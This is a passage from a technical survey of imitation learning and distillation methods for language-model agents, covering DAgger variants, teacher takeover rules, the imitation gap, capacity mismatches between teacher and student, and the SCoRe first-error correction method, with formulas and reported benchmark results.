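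In OLIVE, the student takes all the opening turns, but only the teacher's first turn responds to a history written entirely by the student. By its fifth turn, the teacher has already fixed some of the student's mistakes. The same is true of expert corrections, where the teacher may act for dozens of turns. Turn-level mixing has less of this problem, because each label covers a single turn, given the current history, and the student may act again on the next turn.

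Losing the proof may not matter much in practice, because the guarantee for plain DAgger assumes convex losses and a policy that can fit all the collected states, and neither is certain to hold for a language model. The more practical problem is that a low training loss no longer shows how well the student agrees with the teacher when it acts alone.

### Separating the history from the action

These methods differ in too many ways to show whether DAgger's central idea, expert answers in the learner's own states, helps. Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026) tested it more directly in *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*. For an agent's training example, they choose separately who produces the history up to the current turn and who writes the action in that turn. The student then learns to match the teacher's token probabilities along that action.

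If the teacher produces both the history and the action, the method is cloning with soft labels. If the student produces both, it is on-policy distillation. Student histories with teacher actions correspond to DAgger with $\beta = 0$, apart from the soft labels and the fact that the program replaces old data after each round. Gao and colleagues gave every combination the same number of training examples and tested three models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, in four environments. The teacher was a frozen copy of the student that also received written advice about the task. Averaged over all 12 pairs of model and environment, the success rates were:

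| | Teacher writes the action | Student writes the action |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's history | 75.0% | 74.6% |
| Student's history | 77.1% | 68.9% |

DAgger had the highest success rate in 10 of the 12 pairs. On average, it beat cloning by only about two points and on-policy distillation by eight. So in this experiment, training on the learner's own states helped a little, while having the teacher write the whole action on those states helped much more.

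Gao and colleagues found an uncorrected earlier mistake in 83% to 85% of the student's histories, compared with 14% to 19% of the teacher's, so the student's histories give the teacher many more chances to demonstrate a repair. But with the 8-billion-parameter model, 80% of the teacher's actions at such histories were appropriate when it started from scratch, compared with 56% when it had to continue from the student's reasoning and half of the student's command. After a command has begun with the wrong tool, even the best next token may lead to a useless action.

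This pairing also helped the model recover from mistakes, as DAgger is meant to do. In each of three environments, the researchers resumed the four trained versions of one model from 100 histories that contained mistakes. The version trained on student histories with teacher actions corrected the mistake and completed the task most often. Cloning did better than on-policy distillation on ordinary runs, but the two did about equally well when they had to recover.

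Mixing all four kinds of example in equal parts beat the DAgger pairing by 0.5 to 3.3 points for the 14-billion-parameter model. Using most of the teacher-only examples early and most of the student-only examples late improved results further; a falling $\beta$ produces a similar shift from teacher to student. The teacher was the same model with extra advice, so its actions were never far from what the student could already produce. The advantage of teacher-written actions could be smaller when the teacher is a much larger model.

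### When the teacher should step in

Random or fixed handovers waste the teacher on some turns the student could have managed. Robot-gated methods had to estimate the expert's opinion without calling a person. When the teacher is a language model, the program can get the teacher's probabilities for the student's proposed action before the environment carries it out.

Liu and colleagues base takeovers on that comparison. For each token of the proposal, let $r$ be the teacher's probability divided by the student's. The program computes

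$$g = r - 1 - \ln r,$$

which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. The turn's score $s_t$ is the average of $g$ over its tokens, and the teacher replaces the whole turn with probability

$$\alpha_t = \frac{s_t}{1+s_t}.$$

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.30 and the teacher gives it 0.01, then $g = 2.43$. A turn of such tokens would have a 71% chance of a takeover. As the student improves, the scores fall and the student controls more of the run, without a schedule for $\beta$.

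Other methods use fixed schedules or thresholds. DASH-OPD, for example, has separate thresholds for starting and ending a takeover, as LazyDAgger did. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the random rule did better than a hard threshold. With a 4-billion-parameter teacher, the random rule raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's success rate on ScienceWorld to 27.5%, compared with 22.2% for the best rival method and 26.1% for the teacher.

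Averaging over a turn can hide a single serious error, though. Suppose an agent's 100-token turn is sensible except for the last token, a wrong file name. If the models agree on the first 99 tokens and the last has the probabilities above, the score is 0.024. The chance of a takeover is then only 2.4%, even though the last token determines what the environment does next.

Some of the benefit attributed to takeovers may be available without them. Chen and colleagues developed a method that lets the student branch from points where it was uncertain, and they applied it to agents as well. The program restores the environment to an earlier turn, the student tries a different continuation, and the teacher grades the result without acting. Average success on ALFWorld was 13.8 points higher than with plain on-policy distillation. Restoring the environment is easy in a text simulation but impossible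 after some real actions, such as sending an email.

Methods differ in how they weight the teacher's tokens after a takeover. OLIVE and both software-repair methods use the ordinary log loss, which has the strongest effect on the tokens the student gives the lowest probability. Liu and colleagues multiply each teacher token's loss by the student's probability for it divided by the teacher's, which keeps the objective equal to the reverse KL divergence on the histories in the data. Removing this weight lowered ScienceWorld success from 27.5% to 21.5%. However, the weight also means that a teacher token the student would almost never write has almost no influence on training.

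## When the expert's behaviour is too hard for the learner

An expert's answer is only useful if the learner can act on it. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, make this objection to the usual ways of training small agents. A small model may fail to reproduce the way a large one breaks down a problem, and it may be unable to carry out a step even when it follows the large model's plan. They call DAgger and HG-DAgger "strictly teacher-led" and argue that training data should match the student's abilities. Spelled out, the concern is:

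1. Experts solve tasks partly through steps that the learner can't carry out.
2. Training on such steps leaves either a lasting error or an empty copy, where the learner reproduces the form of the step without the ability behind it.
3. When the expert leads the correction, the expert chooses the steps.
4. The training data therefore exceed the learner's ability.

Suppose a large model fixes a bug with a one-line edit because it has memorised a quirk of some software library. A small model trained on that run hasn't memorised the quirk, but it can learn to edit straight away, and it will then guess on the next bug. It would have learned more from a run in which the large model looked up the documentation first.

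### Three gaps

"Too hard" can mean several things, and they call for different remedies. The learner's policy class may contain nothing close to the expert's policy, in which case the best-in-hindsight loss $\epsilon_N$ stays high however much data the learner collects. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) describes a linear version. If the student starts with weights $w_0$ and the teacher has weights $w_*$, the data transfer only the component

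$$P_X(w_*-w_0),$$

where $P_X$ keeps the part of the difference that the training data $X$ reveal. A low-capacity student also misses whatever lies outside the directions in which its own weights can move. It needs a larger network or easier targets.

The expert may also use information missing from the learner's input. In Super Mario, for example, the expert was a planner that could read the game's internal state. A larger network doesn't help in this case, but another sensor or a longer memory might.

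Finally, a language model may have enough parameters and all the relevant text in its input, but lack the knowledge or reasoning skill to use them. More training can close this gap. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics had much less trouble learning from a strong teacher's solutions than a general model of the same size. Some of the difficulty that seems to come from a model's small size is therefore due to a lack of knowledge.

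### Who chooses the steps

The third premise is true of behaviour cloning, where every state and action comes from the expert. If the learner can't perform the expert's fifth step, the later steps start from states the learner may never reach. Long takeovers have the same problem after the first few steps, because the expert is then responding to states that its own actions produced.

In plain DAgger with $\beta = 0$, the learner reaches every state by itself, so only the labels can be too hard for it. The method is "strictly teacher-led" only in that the expert provides the labels, since the learner's own actions determine which states it visits.

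An expert's choice can be easy to copy but commit the learner to a plan that is too hard for it. In Ross and Bagnell's example of a narrow road between cliffs, any learner can copy the expert's choice at the fork, but not the driving that has to follow. Having the expert label one state at a time doesn't fix this problem.

### Coaching

He, Daumé and Eisner (2012), in *Imitation Learning by Coaching*, gave the first formal treatment of the problem. They replace the expert with a *coach*, whose labels are a compromise between what is best and what the learner is already inclined to do. In round $i$, the label for state $s$ is the *hope action*

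$$\tilde\pi_i(s) = \arg\max_a\ \lambda_i\,\mathrm{score}_{\hat\pi_i}(s,a) - L(s,a),$$

where $L$ is the immediate task loss and the score measures how strongly the current policy favours action $a$. The rest of the algorithm is DAgger. The first round uses the expert's own labels ($\lambda_1 = 0$), because there is no trained policy to score actions yet. In the experiments, $\lambda$ is 1 in the second round and shrinks by a factor of $e$ in each later one.

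Suppose a car is approaching two parked vans. The expert would squeeze between them, and driving around them is slightly worse. The learner currently gives its highest score to driving straight into one. The last four columns show each action's value under the hope formula if the learner's scores don't change.

| Action | Loss | Score | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=0.37$ | $\lambda=0.14$ | $\lambda=0.05$ |
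|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between the vans | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.00 | −0.06 | −0.09 | **−0.10** |
| Around them | 0.15 | 0.6 | **0.45** | **0.07** | **−0.07** | −0.12 |
| Straight ahead | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.00 | −0.57 | −0.78 | −0.86 |

The coach's label is "drive around" for three rounds, then switches to the expert's choice. Like AggreVaTe, the method requires the cost of each action.

The guarantee has the same form as DAgger's. After a number of rounds of order $uT\ln T$, some policy satisfies

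$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\tilde\epsilon_N + O(1),$$

where $\tilde\epsilon_N$ is the lowest average loss that any one policy achieves on the hope actions. The total regret gains an extra term of $2\ell_{\max}n_\lambda$. Here $\ell_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss, and $n_\lambda$ is the last round in which $\lambda$ is large enough to change a label. If $\lambda$ falls exponentially, $n_\lambda$ is small and the term becomes negligible when averaged over many rounds.

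On the same set of states, coaching can't have a lower regret bound than DAgger, although He et al. conclude that it can. The coach's labels differ from the expert's only in the first $n_\lambda$ rounds, so they can reduce the average loss by at most $\ell_{\max}n_\lambda/N$, while the extra term in coaching's bound adds twice that. Coaching can achieve a lower bound only if it leads the learner through different states that are easier to fit with one policy. This is plausible, since gentler labels should prevent the large swings between policies that DAgger can produce.

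The experiments used a task where each feature of an example has a price. A policy decides which feature to buy next, or to stop and let a fixed classifier make its prediction. The loss is

$$L(s,a) = \alpha\cdot\mathrm{cost}(s) - \mathrm{margin}(a),$$

where the margin measures how clearly the classifier favours the right class after the purchase, and $\alpha$ sets the importance of cost. The expert tries each feature and picks the one with the lowest loss.

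On handwritten digits, DAgger improved sharply in its second round, while coaching improved more gradually and ended higher. Coaching also achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and feature cost in almost all settings on three datasets (radar signals, digits and image segments), but it remained far below the expert. He et al. attribute this gap to the limited policy class and suggest nonlinear policies. The policy class can't be the whole explanation, because the expert knows the correct label when it selects features. At the start, two examples with different labels can look almost identical to the learner, yet the expert selects different features for them, which no policy class can do without the missing information.

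### An expert that can see more

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, show how badly this can go. Imagine four doors. The first opens with a fixed code, which the learner can discover by trial and error, and has a reward of 1 behind it. The other three open freely. One of them, chosen at random each time, hides a reward of 2, and the other two hide a penalty of 2. The expert knows which is which and always collects 2. A learner that imitates it sees the expert choose each free door a third of the time and does the same, for an average of

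$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2-2-2) = -\tfrac{2}{3}.$$

For a learner without the expert's knowledge, the best policy is to enter the code and collect a reward of 1. The expert never does this, so the learner gets no example of it. More expert labels don't help, even in the learner's own states.

In general, if the learner sees only $o = f(s)$ and can represent any policy based on it, the policy that best imitates the expert is

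$$\pi_{\text{IL}}(o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi^*(s)\mid f(s)=o\right],$$

the expert's behaviour averaged over everything the learner can't see. Weihs and colleagues call the difference between this policy and the expert's the *imitation gap*.

The gap can also mean that the expert never shows the learner how to look for information. In their lighthouse example, the learner starts in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end, and can see only one step ahead. The expert sees the goal and walks straight to it. From the middle, it goes left in half the cases and right in the other half, so a learner that imitates it wanders at random. If each end is ten steps away, the learner takes 91 steps on average to reach the goal, compared with 19 if it walked to one end and turned back if necessary. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) has a similar example with a tiger behind one of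 two doors, where the expert knows which door is safe and so never demonstrates listening first.

The gap has become a practical problem for language models, because a simple way to make a teacher is to give the reference solution to a copy of the student. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined responses that a 1.7-billion-parameter student had got wrong. Continuing from partway through these responses, the teacher reached the right answer 77% of the time, compared with 37% for the student. With an unrelated solution, the teacher's rate was 32%, so its advantage came from the solution's content. But the student can't see the solution when it works alone, and training with forward KL only brings it to the teacher's average prediction across the possible solutions. If half of those solutions make the teacher certain of one token and half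 make it certain of another, the student's best prediction is 50% each, and training can't reduce the loss below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

*DOPD* (2026) found that giving the teacher information the student lacks helped slightly at first, then made the student worse and its output less varied. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) describes an experiment in which such information lowered reasoning models' accuracy by up to 17% in relative terms. It argues that the risk is greater the more the information presupposes the solution.

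One remedy is to imitate the expert only in states where the learner can reproduce the expert's action. Weihs and colleagues find these states with an auxiliary policy trained purely by imitation, and the main policy relies on reinforcement learning elsewhere. Another remedy is to restrict the expert. *RAIL* (2026) trains the expert to act only on a representation that the learner can recover from its own observations.

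### When a better-informed expert still helps

Experts with extra information are common in robotics and often successful. *Prompt-responsive Object Retrieval with Memory-augmented Student-Teacher Learning* (2025) describes driving systems in which the teacher knows the exact positions of everything on the road and the student learns from images. It also describes legged robots whose teacher knows physical parameters that the student has to infer from recent movements. *PTLD* (2026) uses a DAgger variant to train a robot hand with this kind of teacher, giving the student a history of sensor readings. These methods work because the hidden information affects what the student observes. In the four-door example, nothing the learner could observe reveals the good door in advance.

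Imitation can also succeed when the expert uses information the learner cannot have. *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (Meng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) returns to the problem of buying features. The expert sees both the correct class and the values of features not yet bought. It ranks each candidate feature $a$ by the squared error $b_a$ the classifier would make once that feature was bought, and turns these errors into soft labels proportional to $e^{-b_a/\tau}$, where the temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the labels favour the best candidate. On six datasets, the student matched or beat other methods across a range of budgets. On a set of brain tumour patients, it achieved 90% of the possible gain in accuracy at under a quarter of the cost.

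Soft labels probably help because averaging them can reveal a good compromise. Suppose the expert gives medical tests A, B and C weights of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 for half the patients, and 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50 for the other half. A student that can't tell the patients apart learns the averages, 0.275, 0.45 and 0.275, and orders B, which is nearly the best test for everyone. Hard labels would be A for half the patients and C for the other half, never B. Hope actions, from He and colleagues, similarly favour a good action the learner can manage over the best one. Averaging doesn't help in the four-door example, because the expert gives the coded door no weight.

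### Stronger teachers and smaller students

Most of the evidence about language models comes from behaviour cloning on written solutions. In their study of small models, Li and colleagues trained students on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems and averaged their scores on five benchmarks. They compared training on long, reflective reasoning with training on short reasoning, both from 32-billion-parameter teachers. They also compared a 72-billion-parameter teacher with a 3-billion-parameter one. The table shows the differences in average score, in percentage points, for Qwen2.5 students.

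| Student's parameters | Long minus short reasoning | Large minus small teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| 1.5 billion | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| 3 billion | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| 7 billion | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| 14 billion | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| 32 billion | +13.7 | +6.5 |

The tokens whose ranking changed most during training were mainly stylistic, such as "wait" and "but". This is what we would expect if the student had copied the style of the reasoning without its substance, although it doesn't prove that nothing else changed. The 3-billion-parameter student scored 45.9% when trained on a mix of one part long reasoning to four parts short, compared with 40.3% on long reasoning alone and 43.4% on short alone.

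*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeated the experiment and added the students' scores from before training. Most students scored worse after training, so the table largely shows which data lowered their scores less. The original study had also kept only problems that both teachers solved, which removed one of the stronger teacher's main advantages.

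They then chose 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning puzzles, on which teachers did much better than students. They looked for cases where the smallest students did better with the weaker teacher, but this advantage shrank or reversed for larger students. Among the tasks where training helped, this pattern appeared in eight of 11 when the teachers differed in size, but in only two of ten when they differed in the length of their reasoning. When one teacher was much more accurate than the other, its students did as well or better, mainly because it solved more problems and so supplied more training data. Most results come from single runs with about 100 test questions per task. Even so, the effect of teacher size appears to be common, though a large difference in teacher accuracy can outweigh it.

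A larger comparison suggests that teachers differ in ways other than strength. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), Yang, Lai and colleagues paired 11 teachers with five students and repeated each pairing three times. The table shows four of the teachers and two of the students, with average scores on four sets of mathematics problems.

| Teacher | Teacher's score | 3-billion student | 14-billion student |
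|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion) | 91.1 | 29.6 | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 22.9 | 66.7 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 33.3 | 76.8 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 82.5 | 34.2 | 74.6 |

DeepSeek-R1 was a better teacher than Qwen-3-8B for the larger student and a worse one for the smaller student, as expected from the capability argument. But GPT-OSS-120B was a poor teacher for both, and Yang and colleagues suspect that its style of reasoning was too unfamiliar to the students.

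They propose judging a solution by the student's own predictions. For each token, take its rank among the student's candidates and its *surprisal*, $-\ln p$, then divide the sum of the ranks by the sum of the surprisals. A lower ratio is better. A token with a probability of 0.9 and rank 1 has a ratio of 9.5, and it teaches little because the student already predicts it. One with a probability of 0.001 and rank 60 has a ratio of 8.7 and is probably too hard for the student. A token with a probability of 0.1 that is the student's second choice has a ratio of 0.9. Across the five students, this measure had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with results after training. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise recommends choosing a teacher relative to the student's current ability.

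### Strong teachers on the student's own text

As in cloning, a stronger teacher sometimes fails in on-policy distillation, even though the student supplies the states. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student on mathematics. A teacher of the same size, made from the student by reinforcement learning, closed more than 80% of the gap between student and teacher. A slightly stronger teacher with 7 billion parameters brought no improvement.

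However, the same student improved substantially with a version of the 7-billion-parameter teacher that had received further reinforcement learning, so size wasn't the obstacle. The researchers conclude that a teacher needs a compatible way of reasoning and something new to teach. The original 7-billion-parameter teacher had learned from much the same data as the student, so its higher score didn't reflect any new skill the student could learn.

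In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with four teachers. The strongest, a 4-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, was the worst teacher, and its student scored about 2% on a set of competition problems. The best teacher was a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained in the same way. The strongest model's feedback was worse because, on average, its probabilities favoured the tokens in the student's wrong answers over those in its right ones.

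Yet in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation*, another 4-billion-parameter teacher trained by reinforcement learning worked well with the same student. Like the student, that teacher had started from a base model. Given both results, the difference in size is unlikely to be the problem.

A further cause lies in the training method. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, analyse the common version of on-policy distillation that uses only the token the student wrote. If the student gives that token a probability of $p$, one small update changes the probability by an amount between

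$$\eta\,|A|\,p(1-p)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad 2\eta\,|A|\,p(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A$ is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus that of the student's. Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.9. If the student gives it 0.3, the lower limit is about $0.16\eta$. If the student gives it 0.0001, the limit is about $0.0009\eta$, and the student will write the token only once in 10,000 visits anyway. The token the student most needs to learn is the one that barely moves.

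Some of these mismatches are unrelated to ability. In one batch that Zhang and colleagues examined, the end-of-text token had the largest influence on the rest of the update. The student favoured this token and the teacher almost never used it, a difference in convention that a student of any size could learn.

Ordinary log loss on the teacher's token doesn't have this weakness, so DAgger-style labels can teach a token that the student would never have written. Zhang and colleagues use a related fix, switching to forward KL where the student gives too little probability to the teacher's preferred tokens. This raised average accuracy on mathematics by 1.4 to 2.5 points across three model sizes. They and the *Rethinking* study also recommend training on the teacher's text first. The teacher then chooses the states for a while, which the capability argument warns against, but this early training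 makes later feedback on the student's own states much easier to use.

### Starting with shorter tasks

A curriculum makes the early stages of training easier and then raises the difficulty. In coaching, the labels get harder as $\lambda$ falls. *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) moves from weaker to stronger teachers and takes the difficulty of each example into account. TCOD, the method that Wang and colleagues built for agents, leaves the teacher alone and changes the length of the student's part. At training step $n$, the student acts for about

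$$k = k_{\text{start}} + \lfloor n/\eta \rfloor$$

turns, where $\eta$ now sets the pace. With $k_{\text{start}} = 1$ and $\eta = 2$, the student reaches the full 30 turns after 58 steps.

In the forward version, the student starts from the beginning of the task and the run stops after $k$ turns. In the backward version, the program replays the first part of a successful teacher run and the student takes over about $k$ turns before the end, so it learns the end of the task first. In both versions, the student trains only on its own turns.

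A 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 0.2% on three sets of agent tasks after plain on-policy distillation, and between 18.2% and 18.8% with the curriculum. The 30-billion-parameter teacher averaged 30.3%. A 4-billion-parameter student averaged 27.6% with plain distillation, and the curriculum added at most two points. The curriculum didn't make the teacher's labels any easier, so the smaller student can't have failed because it was inherently unable to learn from that teacher. Long runs full of early mistakes were at least part of the cause.

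The OLIVE study by Wang and colleagues broadly supports this, since both versions of TCOD beat plain on-policy distillation in all five environments. In ScienceWorld, however, both left the student below 1%, whereas the original TCOD study reported 9% to 11% for a student of the same size. A curriculum may not be enough when the student almost never succeeds.

Students sometimes outperformed their teacher. In TCOD's tests on 121 household tasks that the teacher had failed in ten attempts, a 7-billion-parameter student trained with the backward curriculum succeeded 20.7% of the time, compared with 6.6% for the teacher. Selecting tasks this way put the teacher at a disadvantage, and a student trained with plain distillation also beat it, at 13.2%. Still, the result shows that a teacher's ability on a task doesn't strictly limit the student's. The teacher was also a 7-billion-parameter model,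 but it had been trained specifically for household tasks and was far better at them than the general 30-billion-parameter model.

Some tasks remain too hard even when the student does most of the work itself. In Lyu and colleagues' method, the teacher corrects the student's earliest error and then lets the student continue. They report that a few tasks stay unsolved after five such corrections. They treat these tasks as beyond the student's current ability and leave them out of the imitation data.

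## Correcting only the learner's first error

SCoRe (Student-Centered one-step Reinforcement) is the method that goes with the argument that an expert's steps may be too hard for the learner. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Correction to Mastery*, introduced it, then retitled the paper *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* for its 2026 conference version. The student attempts each task by itself, and the teacher rewrites only the earliest step that went wrong. (*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) describes an unrelated SCoRe from 2024, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to correct its own answers.)

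### From a failed attempt to a training example

The agents in this study answer mathematical and factual questions. Each step consists of a written thought, a short piece of code that may call a search engine, and the output. The teacher is Qwen2.5-72B, and the students have 3 to 8 billion parameters. Training data come from the following procedure:

1. The teacher solves a fifth of the training tasks, and the student clones the runs that reached the right answer. This teaches the student the format, so that it doesn't fail immediately when it works alone.
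2. The student attempts a new task from start to finish.
3. The teacher reads the whole run together with the correct answer. If the student got the answer wrong, the teacher names the earliest wrong step and explains the error.
4. The teacher rewrites that step, and the program discards everything after it.
5. The student continues from the rewritten step. If it fails again, the teacher corrects a later step, up to a limit of five corrections.
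6. The program keeps the run if the student reaches the right answer.

The student then trains on half of the kept runs by supervised fine-tuning, and the other half provide starting points for reinforcement learning. Each half contains over 10,000 runs, compared with about 4,100 for the initial cloning. Most tasks that needed help needed only one correction.

One task was to find angle ABC in a triangle where point D lies on side BC, the lengths BA, AD and DC are equal, and angle ACD is 22.5°. The student's plan to use the isosceles triangles was sound, but in its first step it took the wrong two angles of triangle ADC to be equal and calculated that angle CAD was 180 − 2 × 22.5 = 135°. The teacher replaced this step with one stating that CAD equals ACD, which is 22.5°. The student then completed the solution itself, working out that ADC is 135°, so ADB is 45°, and since BA equals AD, ABC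 is also 45°.

The resulting example contains the student's plan, the teacher's step and the student's conclusion, but not the wrong step. The teacher is also instructed not to write as if it were correcting a mistake, so the example reads like a run in which nothing went wrong.

SCoRe fine-tunes on every step in the example, including the student's own. In Lauffer and colleagues' software-repair experiments, imitating the student's turns erased almost all of the gain from corrections. Those turns included long stretches of aimless reading, whereas SCoRe's teacher has had the chance to replace a step that led to a wrong answer. That probably explains the difference, though nobody has tested it directly.

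### Reinforcement learning from the point of error

Fine-tuning on corrected runs still trains the student to imitate. To go further, Lyu and colleagues let it practise the step it got wrong. If the first error was at step $k$, the program gives the student the $k-1$ steps before it and lets the student finish the task alone. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{final}} & \text{if the final answer is right,}\\ R_{\text{key}} & \text{otherwise, if step } k \text{ matches the teacher's correction,}\\ R_{\text{avoid}} & \text{otherwise, if step } k \text{ differs from the original error,}\\ 0 & \text{if the student repeats the error and fails,} \end{cases}$$

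with $R_{\text{final}}$ the largest and $R_{\text{avoid}}$ the smallest of the three positive rewards. In the geometry problem, an attempt that finds CAD to be 22.5° but then slips would earn $R_{\text{key}}$. One that finds 30° would earn $R_{\text{avoid}}$, and one that finds 135° again and fails would earn nothing. A small language model judges whether two steps or answers are equivalent.

Starting late also shortens the run. If a task takes eight steps and the error was at step 6, the student practises only three. The final reward then depends on fewer decisions, so it is easier to tell which decision deserved it. Lyu and colleagues express this as a bound on the variance of the policy gradient, the estimate that determines each training update:

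$$\mathrm{Var}[g_k] \le \frac{C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(h - \frac{\gamma(1-\gamma^{h})}{1-\gamma}\right)^2, \qquad h = H-k+1,$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in the task, $h$ the number left to practise, $\gamma$ the discount applied to later rewards and $C$ a constant. With $\gamma = 0.9$, going from eight steps to three lowers the bound by a factor of 26. This is an upper limit on the variance, so the actual reduction could be much smaller.

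In the geometry problem, the error came in the first step after the plan, so starting late would save almost nothing. The benefit depends on how far students usually get before they go wrong.

*SCOPE* (2026) also concentrates on error steps during reinforcement learning, but the model locates the errors and writes the guidance itself. It succeeded on 89.6% of unseen household tasks in ALFWorld, 23.2 percentage points more than GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that rewards language models only for the outcome.

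### Success as a check on the correction

SCoRe's teacher can be wrong about which step failed or how to fix it. SCoRe therefore relies on the outcome, because a correction was presumably good if the student goes on to solve the task.

This check can pass a correction that teaches the student to guess. In another of Lyu and colleagues' examples, the student was asked which award the performer of "Smoke On The Water" had earned. It found that the song was by Deep Purple, searched for the singer's awards and answered with an Ivor Novello Award, which members of the band had won. The reference answer was the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame. The teacher, which had seen that answer, replaced the step with a search for "Deep Purple Rock and Roll Hall of Fame". The student then answered correctly and the run passed the check. But nothing in the student's history suggested that search, so it could only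 learn to guess the Hall of Fame.

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Repaired Reasoning*, measured how often knowing the answer hides a gap like this. When they gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model the worked solutions to the AIME 2024 problems, its accuracy rose from 71.7% to 99.2%. After they excluded responses that copied a necessary conclusion without deriving it, its accuracy was 75.8%.

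Even so, checking repairs by their outcome seems better than not checking them. Shen and colleagues use a loop similar to SCoRe's for mathematical reasoning. An outside model repairs the student's earliest error, the student continues from there, and the repair is kept for training only if the final answer is right. In a separate test on 100 failed solutions, one repair led to a right answer in 51% of cases, up to two in 85% and up to three in 95%. When they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student without the check, its average score on three competitions fell from 44.2% to 40.6%. The difference is 13 answers out of 360, so it is suggestive at best.

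The outcome check also discards good corrections. If a student uses a correction perfectly but then makes an unrelated mistake that the teacher can't help it recover from, SCoRe leaves the run out of the fine-tuning data. *SteerDistill* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead checks each correction where it happens. A program compares the student's run with a successful teacher run on the same task and stops at the first point where their effects on the environment differ. The teacher explains what the student overlooked, and the student rewrites its step. If the new step has the same effect as the teacher's, the program keeps it, even if the student later fails the task.

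Having the student write the correction also addresses the capability gap more directly, since a step the student has just carried out can't be beyond its ability. On a set of tool-use tasks, four unguided retries produced a correct action at only 9.6% of the points where the student had gone wrong. With guidance, the figure was 82.3%. The students in this study were compressed copies of their teachers, with each weight stored in fewer bits, so the capability gap was smaller than it would be for a small model learning from a much larger one. Comparing effects also assumes that there is one right path, so a student that found a different but valid solution would appear to have gone wrong.

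### What correction adds and what reinforcement learning adds

Lyu and colleagues tested SCoRe on four sets of mathematics problems and four sets of questions that require several searches. The table shows average scores across all eight. The cloning baseline is trained on the teacher's runs for the full set of tasks, while SCoRe starts with only a fifth of them.

| Training | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
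|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 43.0 | 38.3 | 37.3 |
| Cloning, then GRPO | 48.2 | 41.5 | 41.5 |
| Corrected runs | 46.1 | 42.0 | 40.1 |
| Corrected runs, then reinforcement learning on whole tasks | 48.4 | | |
| SCoRe without key-step rewards | 49.7 | | |
| Full SCoRe | 52.3 | 46.7 | 47.5 |

The 72-billion-parameter teacher scored 51.1 when prompted to use the same tools.

Replacing the teacher's runs with corrected ones raised the 7-billion-parameter student's score by 3.1 points, and reinforcement learning added another 6.2. The 3-billion-parameter student gained slightly more from the corrected runs, at 3.7 points. This is consistent with the capability argument, but the difference is too small to be strong evidence for it.

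However, the table suggests that corrected runs matter little as fine-tuning data if ordinary reinforcement learning follows. A student that practised whole tasks after learning from corrected runs scored 48.4, compared with 48.2 for one that had learned from the teacher's runs. Corrections seem to help mainly by showing where practice should start. Starting at the error instead of the beginning raised the score from 48.4 to 52.3, and the key-step rewards accounted for 2.6 points of the final score. Lyu and colleagues took most of their figures for GRPO from an earlier paper, so differences in training data or settings could hide a larger effect of the corrected runs.

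Two further results also suggest that the student benefited much more from practising at the point of error than from seeing the right step there. Doubling the number of corrected runs used for fine-tuning, from 5,000 to 10,000 for each kind of task, brought no clear gain. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse steps without any new attempts, barely improved on fine-tuning when it used the same corrections as SCoRe's reinforcement learning.

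It is also unclear how much of the first 3.1 points comes from the teacher's edits. Most of the text in a corrected run is the student's own, and training a model on its own successful attempts can help by itself. None of the reported comparisons includes a model trained only on the student's unaided successes.

The small differences in the table should be read with caution because two of the eight benchmarks have only 30 problems each. One more correct answer on either adds 0.4 points to the average, so the student's lead over its teacher equals about three such problems. In the detailed scores from the 2025 version, three problems also account for more than half of the gain from key-step rewards.

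A second reason for caution is that the teacher model also judged the mathematical answers. But SCoRe also did well when a program checked for exact matches. On four sets of mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter student averaged 49.3%, compared with 41.8% for an earlier method based on cloning.

### Getting past the teacher

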